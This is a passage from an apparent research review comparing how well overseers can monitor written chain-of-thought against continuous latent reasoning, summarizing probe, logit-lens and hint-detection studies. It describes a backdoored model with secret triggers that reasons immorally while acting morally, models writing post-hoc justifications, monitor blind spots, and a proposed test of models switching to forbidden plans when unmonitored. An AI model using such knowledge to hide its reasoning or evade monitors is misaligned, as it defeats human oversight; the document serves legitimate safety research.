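
Redwood Research has asked companies to state what test results would convince them that a new architecture doesn't reduce monitorability. The most informative test for the dispute about language and discreteness would train four versions of the same base model, one each to reason in ordinary text, invented tokens, soft tokens and Coconut-style vectors. Ramji and colleagues have already trained the same base models to reason in words and in invented tokens, so the main thing missing from that half of the comparison is a monitor.

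The four versions would need the same problems, the same amount of reinforcement learning and similar final accuracy. Their reasoning should be of similar length, because longer chains tend to be easier to monitor and Abstract Chain-of-Thought is much shorter than written reasoning. The problems would have to be too hard to solve without intermediate steps. Researchers could then plant a hint that changes the model's answer and measure how often a monitor detects the hint's influence. The monitor would first read the raw reasoning, then use a translator trained on an equal number of examples for each version.

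If discreteness helps by itself, monitors should do better with invented tokens than with Coconut-style vectors once both have a translator. If natural language is what helps, monitors reading the raw reasoning should do about equally badly with both, and nearly as well with soft tokens as with ordinary text. Repeating the measurements as reinforcement learning continues would show how quickly ordinary text loses its advantage.

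## The case that continuous reasoning can be overseen as well

Researchers have built simple translators for continuous thoughts. Some people take the results as a sign that an overseer with good tools would lose little if models stopped writing out their reasoning, and might even see more.

### Why hidden states might be better evidence

A chain of thought leaves out part of what produced the answer, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the hidden states at any one layer do too. They argue that an incomplete record can still be a valuable safeguard. They made this argument in defense of written reasoning, but it also works for an incomplete reading of vectors.

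Written reasoning may also become less informative, though this is still a forecast. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2026) share Schulz's concern about length penalties, and add that training may accidentally affect the chain of thought and that larger models may depend on it less. In their tests, however, monitors did better with the chain of thought than with a model's actions alone, and today's leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

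A LessWrong post, *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?*, starts from the forecast. A model uses the same weights to reason and to answer, so training how it talks to users can also change how it writes its reasoning. Continuous thoughts look so different from ordinary output that this training might not affect them. The post also argues that a continuous thought can compress a whole sentence into one vector. If written reasoning will become unreadable anyway, one vector may be easier to interpret than a string of strange tokens that all influence one another. The post estimates about an 80% chance that its main point is false, and treats compression as its weakest argument because the ideas in a single vector may be hard to separate.

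iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* add an argument about deception. Many models can control what they write in a chain of thought, so they could write a misleading one. A continuous thought has no readable surface to fake, and the notes suggest that models would have less control over how a tool interprets it. But the continuous thoughts are not the only place where a model computes. It can work out an answer from the question while its continuous thoughts do nothing useful, much as a model can write a chain of thought that it doesn't need. The notes themselves still lean toward the view that latent reasoning is worse for safety.

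*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) makes the broader claim that ordinary models that write out their reasoning do that reasoning in their hidden states, not in the text. Extra reasoning might help these models because of the words, because of the hidden states behind the words, or because it allows more computation. Wang compared methods built on each explanation, giving each the same amount of computation. On grade-school math, methods that worked on hidden states beat the best alternative by 1.9 percentage points. Corrupting the text while keeping the important hidden states also did 4.9 points less damage than the reverse.

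The result changed with the task. When a question-answering system had to follow a written search plan, methods that worked on the text scored 2.3 points higher, and corrupting the text did more damage than disrupting the hidden states. On harder math that rewarded search, extra computation scored 3.4 points higher. Wang concludes that researchers should study hidden states by default, but accepts that text can be part of the reasoning when a task forces the model to use it. A safety case built on the chain of thought depends on those tasks. The evidence is a good reason to inspect hidden states, but overseers can do that in models that also write out their reasoning.

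### Probes, lenses and verbalizers

The simplest tool is a linear probe. It takes a hidden state h and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where p is the estimated probability of some property, such as deception, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples that they have already labeled. A probe costs almost nothing to run, but it answers only the question it learned.

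The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Verbalizers, such as the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, are language models trained to describe hidden states or answer questions about them.

A small trained reader can sometimes match a verbalizer. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested this on CODI, a method that trains one model to reason both in text and in six continuous thoughts, and aligns the hidden states that the two kinds of reasoning produce just before the answer. The reader saw the continuous thoughts of a CODI model built on GPT-2, but not the question, and had to pick the model's answer from four candidates. It was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 35.9% when the researchers replaced the thoughts with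 zeros. A verbalizer with 1.7 billion parameters scored 76.8% but used 648 times as much computation.

Both readers were trained on thousands of labeled examples. A third method, which inserts a hidden state into the original model and asks for an interpretation without extra training, scored 24.5%, no better than guessing. The iter.ca notes describe a similar difficulty with open questions. Their verbalizer was trained on three tasks that were mostly about the final answer, and its descriptions were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it output 72, the answer to the problem.

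### Detecting reliance on a hint

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared written and continuous reasoning directly. They added a hint to each problem, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and asked monitors whether it had changed the model's answer. To determine whether it had, they ran each problem with and without the hint and counted a case as positive only if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different one without it.

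All four models came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. One answered immediately, one wrote its reasoning, and two used six continuous thoughts. One of those two was a CODI model, and the other used SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder that learns to turn each continuous thought back into a written step. The original models did not all follow hints, so Ferreira and colleagues trained them further until they did.

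The text monitors read either the written reasoning or the top ten logit-lens tokens for each continuous thought. The probes used hidden states at the answer. One text monitor, Qwen3-14B, needed only a prompt. The others needed labels, and the probes used about 1,500 math problems and 1,100 commonsense questions.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a case where the model relied on the hint than to one where it didn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. The figures for the familiar datasets are calculated from the scores on new datasets and the reported changes, so they could be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

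| Model and monitor | Math | New math dataset | Commonsense | New commonsense dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, prompted reader | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written reasoning, trained reader | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, trained reader of logit-lens tokens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
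| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

On familiar math problems, monitors did almost as well with continuous reasoning as with written reasoning. On familiar commonsense questions, the CODI probe beat every monitor of written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than the form of the reasoning.

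The last row shows that probes did just as well on a model that did no intermediate reasoning, so they can't have needed to read any. They mostly relied on the predicted answer token, where copying a hint seems to leave a recognizable trace. This is useful for catching copied answers, but it doesn't show whether an overseer could follow a plan through a series of continuous thoughts.

The continuous thoughts probably helped the models solve math problems. Without hints, the CODI model solved 55.5% of them, while the model that answered immediately solved 25.5%. On commonsense questions, the CODI model did slightly worse than the model that answered immediately. Following a hint takes no reasoning on either task.

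In math, written reasoning helped show when a model had relied on the hint, because the model's answer contradicted its last written step in 79% of those cases, compared with 4% of the others. One model calculated 80 and then answered 60. Commonsense reasoning is less constrained, and the models could write plausible support for whatever answer the hint suggested. The SIM-CoT decoder was little help there, because it turned every continuous thought into a phrase beginning with "People".

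The monitors trained on labeled examples also depended on familiar data. On the new commonsense dataset, the SIM-CoT probe fell to 0.53, below the 0.63 from checking whether the answer matched the hint. The prompted reader, which was not trained on examples, lost at most 0.05 on either new dataset, but the continuous models had no equivalent monitor.

### Recovering arithmetic from continuous thoughts

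In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) asked whether the steps themselves could be recovered. They trained Coconut and CODI models from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and the same billion-parameter Llama, each with six continuous thoughts. On two logic benchmarks, the models almost always gave the same answers without any continuous thoughts, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning steps only in math, where the models needed at least some of their continuous thoughts.

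One problem was to work out how long 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each would take. The logit lens showed 30, 40 and 70 at successive points in the GPT-2 Coconut model's reasoning, the values a person would write down. To check for such sequences automatically, Dilgren and Wiegreffe started from the answer and searched backward through the top ten tokens at each position for every step of a known solution.

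For the GPT-2 Coconut model, this search found a complete solution in 65% of the problems the model answered correctly, or 93% when the search could also take numbers from the question. For the other three models, it found one in 65% to 71% of such problems with the question's numbers but only 8% to 17% without them, because those models' vectors held intermediate results but few of the numbers used to calculate them. The search found solutions borrowed from unrelated problems at most 8% of the time, so it did not succeed with just any solution.

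An overseer usually has no known correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method. It takes the top number at each position, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests each one by changing the question. For example, if 30 stands for 3 crosswords times 10 minutes, changing the question to 2 crosswords should change the vector's top number to 20. The method needs access to the model's hidden states and the ability to rerun the model, but no labeled examples. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, it recovered a full solution for 67% of correct answers when every check had to succeed, and for 93% when one check in three was enough.

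The method recovered solutions far less often when models answered incorrectly, by up to 62 percentage points. An overseer could use this as a warning sign, but often couldn't see what went wrong. The method also depends on arithmetic, which provides a short list of possible steps and a firm prediction for each. There is no similar list or set of predictions for checking whether a vector means "the user won't notice".

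A decoded number may also play no part in producing the answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control model that had fixed extra tokens in place of continuous thoughts, so it never fed a hidden state back. Intermediate results were readable at those positions too, more often than in CODI. Aswal and colleagues also tested how much continuous thoughts contributed by removing them from two models built on GPT-2. Accuracy on math fell from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI.

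These drops may overstate how much continuous thoughts contribute, since a model can fail without them because it has never practiced answering that way. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, trained a single Llama model to answer immediately, after reasoning in text, or after reasoning in continuous thoughts. It solved 36.7% of grade-school problems immediately and 41.6% with continuous thoughts, so most of its ability on these problems did not depend on the continuous thoughts. They still had some effect, since replacing an intermediate value stored in them sometimes changed the answer as expected.

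### Looking for bad intentions

Neither hints nor arithmetic involves a malicious model. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tried to create one with MoralChain, a set of 12,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. In one situation, Mia's friends are making fun of her sister, and Mia can defend her sister or join in.

Ramjee trained a GPT-2 model in Coconut's usual stages to respond to two secret triggers. When only the first appeared in the prompt, the model was meant to reason immorally but choose a moral final action. When both appeared, its final action was meant to be immoral too. The second trigger alone was meant to have no effect. In tests, the model acted morally in 91.7% of cases with only the first trigger and in 12.4% with both.

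Ramjee tested whether a monitor could recognize when the model had been given only the first trigger, in which case it acted well but had learned to reason badly. He trained linear probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, then tested them on distinguishing prompts with only the first trigger from prompts with none. The probes needed access to the continuous thoughts and labels from 10,000 training situations. A probe on the first continuous thought was right 89.4% of the time, but accuracy fell at every step, reaching 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee interprets the decline as the model planning something bad and then suppressing it, and recommends monitoring the early thoughts.

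A simpler explanation is that a probe could succeed by detecting the first trigger in the prompt, since that trigger was present in one group and absent from the other in both training and testing. The trigger's influence might also fade as the model moves further from the prompt, which would produce the same decline.

In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima shows that a probe can score perfectly by detecting information that was already in the input. The experiment used a tiny looped model trained on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. Probes detected the leak perfectly at every loop, but probes on the input embeddings alone were also perfect, as were probes on the model before it had learned to exploit anything. The equivalent check for MoralChain would be a probe on the prompt, before the first continuous thought.

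The continuous thoughts may have affected the model's answers in MoralChain. With both triggers present, the model behaved morally in 43.7% of cases when it had two continuous thoughts and in 12.4% when it had six. But most of its answers were already immoral with two, and because both triggers stay in the prompt, the model could respond to them directly when it wrote the answer.

### Behavior that nobody labeled

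All these monitors were built to detect something specified in advance, which is the main difference between them and a person reading text. Guan and colleagues value the chain of thought partly because it can reveal things that are hard to test for, such as whether a model knows it is being evaluated or has goals that have not yet affected its behavior. A reader can notice such a statement without having trained on examples of it, but a probe for hint-following would miss it.

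A monitor's design can also make some changes impossible to see. The reader built by Wang, Zhou and colleagues can check messages that AI agents pass to one another as cached vectors. It caught 93.1% of swapped messages in a simulated exchange, with a target of 5% false alarms. To save computation, it first compresses each message m with a linear function f. If a change d satisfies f(d) = 0, then

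f(m + d) = f(m)

and the reader sees no difference, even if the change matters to the agent that receives the message.

Text monitors miss some problems too, and probes sometimes catch them. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared language models that read chains of thought with methods that need less compute on seven monitoring tasks, and no method was best on all of them. When a model writes out its reasoning, overseers can use both text monitors and probes. Moving to continuous thoughts would remove the text and give overseers no new kind of probe.

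It is also unclear whether the encouraging results will hold for larger models and longer reasoning. The three main studies used models of about a billion parameters or fewer, with at most ten continuous thoughts, while written chains can run to thousands of tokens. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) extends probing and intervention to models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is still small. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model barely changed the share of solutions they could recover from CODI, but cut the share for Coconut by up to 49 percentage points.

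The training matters as much as the size. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which may keep their vectors close to language. *Latent reasoning sprint 1*, a LessWrong post, reports that a decoder trained on ordinary text tokens read CODI's vectors better than one trained on the vectors themselves. Cywinski and colleagues warn that models trained purely by reinforcement learning, with no written examples to imitate, may develop much stranger representations. The readable vectors are therefore weak evidence that oversight can work without natural language, because training on natural language may be what made them readable.

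### A test with undisclosed behavior

In a better test, the auditors would not know what to look for. Researchers would use two versions of a large model, one that reasons in text and one that reasons in continuous thoughts, matched as in the four-way comparison proposed earlier. A separate team would give both versions the same unwanted behavior, such as sabotaging one kind of software project while passing the usual checks. The team would repeat this with many behaviors and leave some pairs of models without any.

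Researchers could test whether the behaviors need intermediate reasoning by training each version to work with and without its reasoning, as Cywinski and colleagues did, and checking that the behavior disappears when the reasoning is removed. They would also run every probe on the prompt alone to rule out the problem Fatima found.

One group of auditors would read the text. Another would examine the continuous thoughts using verbalizers and probes trained on other behaviors, without labeled examples of the hidden behavior. A third would get both the text and the hidden states of the model that wrote it. All three would have the same time and computing budget. They would gain points for describing the hidden behavior correctly and lose points for reporting one in a clean model.

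If the second group did as well as the third, overseers would lose little by giving up written reasoning. If it found only behaviors similar to those its probes had learned, the text would be providing something that current tools can't replace. If the LessWrong post's forecast is right, the advantage of reading text should shrink as the models get larger and their reinforcement learning gets longer.

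## Whether sampling makes a model commit to one line of reasoning

The first of the four claims for sampling was that it makes a model settle on a plan as it goes. Commitment can mean two things here. Each token the program draws commits the record, since the log now contains that token and later steps follow it. The model commits when its hidden states favor one answer so strongly that further reasoning is unlikely to change the answer.

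A model can write down a line of reasoning without being committed to it. It might write that it will ask the user for permission while its cached hidden states still support going ahead without asking. It might also settle on an answer before it writes anything, then write out reasoning that could not have changed that answer. The claim that sampled reasoning makes a model safer therefore requires either that the model commits to the reasoning it writes, or that the written text stops it from following a line of reasoning it hasn't written down.

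### A search with two branches

Suppose arrows lead from a starting point R to A and B, from A to C and D, and from B to E and F. The model has to say whether the arrows lead from R to F or to an unconnected point, G.

A model that reasons in sampled tokens must name either A or B first. If it names A, it will look at C and D, find that neither is F, and go back to B. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts can represent A and B together, then C, D, E and F together, so it finds F in two steps. The model using sampled tokens can also list "A, B" and then "C, D, E, F", but it needs at least one token for each point. Sampling therefore still allows a model to consider several options, but the model must write them one by one if they are to appear in the text.

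Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can carry out the continuous version. In their construction, the thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over every point v in V_c

where V_c is the set of points within c arrows of the start and u_v is the embedding of point v. The thought also keeps earlier points, so t₁ combines R, A and B, and t₂ combines all seven connected points. The first layer records where each arrow begins and ends. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow that begins at a point it already contains, and adds the point where that arrow ends. A small network then removes faint traces of other points and evens out the weights. To answer, the model checks which of the two candidates appears more strongly in the vector.

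This takes D continuous thoughts, where D is the diameter of the graph, meaning the largest number of arrows on any shortest route. The best method known for written reasoning by a model with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² tokens for a graph with n points. Ignoring constant factors, a graph with 1,000 points and a diameter of 10 would need 10 continuous thoughts, or about a million tokens of written reasoning.

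The theorem compares two known methods and doesn't prove that written reasoning must be slower. Zhu and colleagues list a lower bound on the number of tokens as future work. Their continuous thoughts are also very large vectors, with a separate direction for every item in the vocabulary.

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) have since supplied part of the missing bound by proving that the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of arrows. Their proof applies to an idealized language model that can carry only a fixed amount of information across any point in its text at each step. Real models may not have exactly this limit, but the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly linearly with problem size.

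Xu and Sato (2025) prove in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that latent reasoning can solve problems that written reasoning cannot if the number of steps may grow only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Their proof concerns a broader class of problems and relies on standard assumptions in complexity theory. Latent reasoning has this advantage because it can do many independent operations in one step. But the result assumes that the written reasoning is deterministic. When a model samples its tokens at random, it can estimate some quantities, such as the number of solutions to a puzzle, that deterministic latent reasoning cannot. Sampling can therefore help a model explore, even though each draw commits the record to one token.

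### How small models learn to keep several routes

Zhu and colleagues also trained two-layer models from scratch on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented words. For example, given that Rex is a dax, every dax is a wug, and every wug is a blicket, the model must choose whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. Each statement is like an arrow in the search example. A two-layer model using continuous thoughts solved nearly all the puzzles. A model of the same size using written reasoning solved about 75%, and a 12-layer one solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

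As the theory predicts, the continuous thoughts resembled the embeddings of the points the model could have reached by then. The model kept other routes available but increasingly favored the correct one. By the fourth step, arrows on that route received an average attention score of 2.23, compared with 0.61 for all arrows at the edge of the search.

These models saw only one correct route per puzzle during training, but surprisingly they learned to track other routes too. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Emergence of Superposition* with a number μ, which sets how strongly a thought adds the points one arrow away. If μ is too small, the model barely searches. If it is too large, the model favors whichever point has the most arrows leading to it. Suppose two arrows lead to one point and a single arrow leads to another. Their scores are 2μ and μ, so a softmax would give the first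 point e^μ times the weight of the second. That is about 2.7 times the weight when μ is 1, and 148 times when μ is 5. The model could then drop the correct route because fewer arrows lead to its next point.

The proof shows that training with continuous thoughts makes μ rise and then level off, so several routes keep comparable weights. In earlier analyses of transformers without continuous thoughts, similar quantities grew without limit. The proof covers a simplified second layer with no softmax in its attention, and assumes that the first layer is already trained.

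Other small models seem to extend a search one arrow at a time. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a recurrent-depth model that could follow a route of N arrows only if it ran for at least N rounds. With N − 1 rounds, it did no better than chance.

### What larger and pretrained models do

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for superposition in existing models that received soft tokens, in pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut, and in small models trained from scratch.

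Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that in QwQ-32B, a soft token, which blends several candidate tokens, had almost the same effect as the most probable token alone. To find where the difference disappeared, they used the logit lens to compare the model's predictions from the two inputs at five of its 64 layers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions was at most about 0.1 and fell to about 0.0001 in the middle layers. They conclude that the blend collapses within the first few layers, although they took no measurements between the first layer and the seventeenth. The blend also collapsed when they gave 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight. Many of the model's own blends combined punctuation marks or formatting characters, so a model that preserved them would still not have been weighing two plans.

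Coconut models failed to use superposition for another reason, which is that they could answer about as accurately without their continuous thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on ProsQA and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. Its accuracy was 99.0% with or without the continuous thoughts. Removing them from three other models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

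The logit lens showed why. In the Coconut model, the final answer dominated from the first step, whereas a model trained to reason in text first favored the next link in the chain, and favored the final answer only at the end. Coconut had apparently learned a shortcut, working out the answer while it read the question and then copying it through its continuous thoughts. It committed to an answer early without any sampling, on a task that Hao and colleagues had designed to require a search. The shortcut doesn't work everywhere, since Aswal and colleagues found that removing the continuous thoughts did lower Coconut's accuracy on math.

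Only the models trained from scratch seemed to need their continuous thoughts on ProsQA. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | With continuous thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 2 layers, from scratch, single run | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| 2 layers, from scratch, average of three runs | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 layers, average of three runs | 96.9 | 33.2 |
| 8 layers, average of three runs | 83.4 | 67.9 |
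| 12 layers, average of three runs | 71.7 | 54.4 |

In the two-layer model, the correct next point dominated each thought, but its neighbors also had substantial probability. The fall in accuracy to 13.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates, probably also reflects a lack of training in answering without the thoughts. In the repeated runs, the 8- and 12-layer models lost much less accuracy, and the final answer appeared early in their thoughts too. Evidently, deeper models could learn the shortcut even without pretraining.

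Vector width also mattered. Two-layer models with vectors of 64 numbers or fewer solved at most 65% of the puzzles and gained little from continuous thoughts, while those with vectors of 768 numbers solved nearly all of them. This fits the theory, because a vector needs enough room to hold many points at once.

Coconut and CODI also seem to make little use of alternative solutions. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which neither benefited from training on additional correct solutions to the same problem. *MUX* (2026) tries to prevent shortcuts by giving each continuous step a training target that is readable and compatible with a parallel search.

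### Why pretraining favors commitment

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the collapse of soft tokens to next-token prediction. The next token in a training text is always one particular token, so training rewards a model for keeping token identities apart and for choosing one in its last layers. A blend of tokens is unlike anything in the training data, and the model treats it as the nearest ordinary token.

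To test this, they gave equal blends of random tokens to Pythia-1B, an open model whose developers saved copies throughout its training. The entropy of the finished model's predictions dropped sharply in the last layers, however many tokens were blended, but in a copy with random weights it stayed near its maximum. Across the saved copies, final-layer entropy fell gradually as training went on.

This fits their explanation but does not prove it. Any model that learns to predict text will become more confident in its last layers, and it could still hold information about the other tokens in a form that the logit lens doesn't show. Training on discrete tokens also doesn't always cause a collapse, since two-layer models that first learned to solve the puzzles in text still represented several routes at once after they switched to continuous thoughts.

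*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) measured the loss more directly. One experiment gave the model a blend of word embeddings, half "blood" and a quarter each "grass" and "sky", and asked for its color. A model that preserved the blend would give red a probability of about 50%. The average over six such sets of words and ten wordings of the question was 99.5%.

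Backour then scored how well hidden states preserved blends of two tokens. A score of 1 means the states kept the original proportions, and 0 means they jumped from one token to the other at the halfway point. The score fell from 0.63 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.13 in the 27-billion-parameter one, and Gemma 4 models showed the same trend. Untrained copies of the same architectures scored between 0.57 and 0.82. The architecture causes some of the loss, but training causes much more, and the loss grows with model size.

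Even if every layer preserved blends perfectly, feeding probabilities back into the model would still destroy them. For a blend of tokens A and B, let u be the share of A minus the share of B, so that u is 0 for an equal blend and 1 for pure A. If neither token has an overall advantage, one step changes u to

u′ = tanh(Lu/2)

where L measures how differently A and B would make the model rank the next pair of candidates. When L is above 2, the larger share grows. At L = 4, a 60:40 blend becomes about 69:31, then 82:18, 93:7 and 97:3. When L is below 2, all blends drift toward 50:50, and the model loses track of which token was ahead. In the two models where Backour measured it, L was mostly above 2.

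Repeatedly applying the softmax can make Soft Thinking settle on one path without a random draw. Coconut feeds its hidden state back in without a softmax, so this part of the analysis doesn't apply to it.

### Settling before writing

Ordinary reasoning models may also commit before they have written much. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave harmful and harmless requests to four open reasoning models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. A linear probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, though the token itself was a poor predictor.

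A probe could do this by recognizing the kinds of request that a model usually refuses, which wouldn't show that the model had already decided. Ri and colleagues therefore also cut chains of thought short and sampled eight final responses from each cut. They measured 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the responses agree. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about the value for a 95-to-5 split. But the program had drawn many tokens by then, which may have helped fix the outcome.

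Much of the later deliberation had no detectable effect on the final response. Between 15% and 34% of chains switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches made no statistically significant difference. The rest usually moved the response in the direction the text suggested.

Refusal may be an unusually easy decision, since a model often only has to recognize what kind of request it has received. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that how early a model settles on an answer depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. They compared probes on the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b with a monitor that read only the text. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could identify the model's final answer almost from the start, long before the monitor could. On graduate-level science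 questions, the probes and the monitor improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but a gap remained for gpt-oss-120b. Larger models settled earlier on the general-knowledge questions, so early commitment may become more common as models improve.

But a probe that seems to detect a decision may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several possible answers and probed it just before it named a wrong one. The probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. The final answer also couldn't be read before the model began to write, yet the model went on to solve 98.7% of the puzzles. On general-knowledge questions, by contrast, a different probe on Qwen3-8B read the final answer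 better than the next candidate. So models sometimes settle on an answer early, but a successful probe isn't enough to show that they have.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the moment of commitment without a probe. They kept only chains of thought that had made the model much more confident in its answer, cut each one off after each sentence in turn, and made the model answer at every cut. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. A Gemma 4 model reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

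Before that sentence, models sometimes held a different answer with high confidence and later dropped it. The text before the jump also affected the final answer. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when a fifth of the numbers before the jump were changed, compared with 95% for changes after it. On such problems, the model seems to commit while it writes, partly because of what it has written. But separate attempts at the same math problem shared most of their temporary guesses, so random draws did not send each attempt in its own direction.

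### Committing early to a bad plan

Committing early to a plan makes a model safer only if the plan is good. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found in *Therefore I am. I Think* that a probe could predict whether a model would use an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they shifted the model's hidden states along the probe's direction, the decision reversed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the task. The written reasoning then often justified the new choice. An overseer reading this reasoning would find a sensible argument that had not led to the decision. The argument could still expose a harmful plan by mentioning it, but the model would have had little chance to talk itself out of the plan.

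Making a model settle on caution early also has drawbacks. Ri and colleagues tested SafePath, a defense that inserts a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it cut compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. The model became more cautious without getting better at telling the two apart. Switches that affected the outcome fell from 0.19 per chain to 0.03.

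An overseer needs the model to settle on a choice late enough that its written objections can change the outcome, but before it acts. Superposition could delay the choice too long. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, the vector holds every reachable point until the last step compares the candidates. If A were an acceptable plan and B a forbidden one, a monitor that could read the vector perfectly would see both but could not tell which the model would choose. With sampled text, the monitor would at least see the model name A. That is reassuring only if B is no longer available to the model. The experiments on early settling did not test this, because they tracked the answer the model eventually gave and not the alternatives it left unwritten.

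### A test on a large model trained from scratch

The clearest signs of superposition come from tiny models that learned a single kind of puzzle. The large models that lose it were pretrained on discrete text, which may have taught them to commit to one line of reasoning. To separate the effect of sampling from that of pretraining, researchers would have to train three models from scratch on the same broad data, each with several billion parameters. From early in training, one would reason in sampled tokens, one in soft tokens and one in returned hidden states. The soft-token model would show how much the softmax makes a model commit without sampling. The researchers should also vary width separately from depth, because width mattered so much in the small models.

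The problems would include a clue that arrives late. In the search example, the model would take its first step from R and only then learn which branch, A or B, was blocked. The blocked branch would be chosen at random, so the model could not work out the answer while reading the question, which rules out Coconut's shortcut. Researchers would count how many more steps the model needed after the clue. A model that had kept the other branch available should answer almost immediately, while one that had dropped it would have to search again. Researchers would exclude cases where the model had written out both branches, since an overseer could see those. As in the test with undisclosed behavior, each model would also practice answering with steps missing.

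In a second version, A would be an acceptable plan and B a forbidden one. The late clue would be that nobody was still monitoring the model, and researchers would measure how often and how quickly it switched to B.

If only the model that reasons in tokens had to search again, we could attribute its commitment to sampling. If it could switch as quickly as the model that returns hidden states, sampling would have committed only the written reasoning to one line, and overseers could not assume the model had dropped a plan just because it had not written the plan down. If all three models had to search again, large-scale training would be producing commitment by itself, and overseers would lose little on this point by giving up the sampling step.

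## How sampled tokens limit hidden serial computation

Whether a model commits to what it writes depends largely on its training. The second claim for sampling is that long serial reasoning must pass through tokens. This depends on the architecture, so researchers can calculate a limit on hidden serial reasoning without running the model.

A computation is serial if each step needs the result of the one before, as in multiplying 17 by 24, adding 5 and then doubling the total. Checking 1,000 names against a list is parallel, because 1,000 people could each check one name at the same time.

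### How information moves through a transformer

A transformer's hidden states can be laid out as a grid, with text positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Without sampling, information can move up to the next layer at the same position, or right through the cache to a higher layer at a later position. In a model with 26 layers, a chain of dependent steps can therefore pass through at most 26 layers, whether it stays at one position or crosses 30,000 positions.

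A model can continue a calculation past its top layer only by putting the result in a sampled token, which goes back in at the first layer. Suppose, for illustration, that a task needs 100 operations in a row and the model can do ten in one pass. After the tenth, the model has to write down enough for the next pass to continue. The text need not show every operation, but an overseer should find some trace of the calculation about every ten operations.

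### Counting the longest path

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth. They based it on circuit depth, an idea from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. They chose this over counting layers because designers disagree about what counts as a layer, and some kinds of layer do more computation in sequence than others.

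A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, connected by wires that form no loops. Here each wire carries one number. A gate may combine two numbers with an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger one. Or it may transform one number with a function made of smooth pieces, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate has its own processor, depth determines how long the circuit takes to run, however many gates run in parallel.

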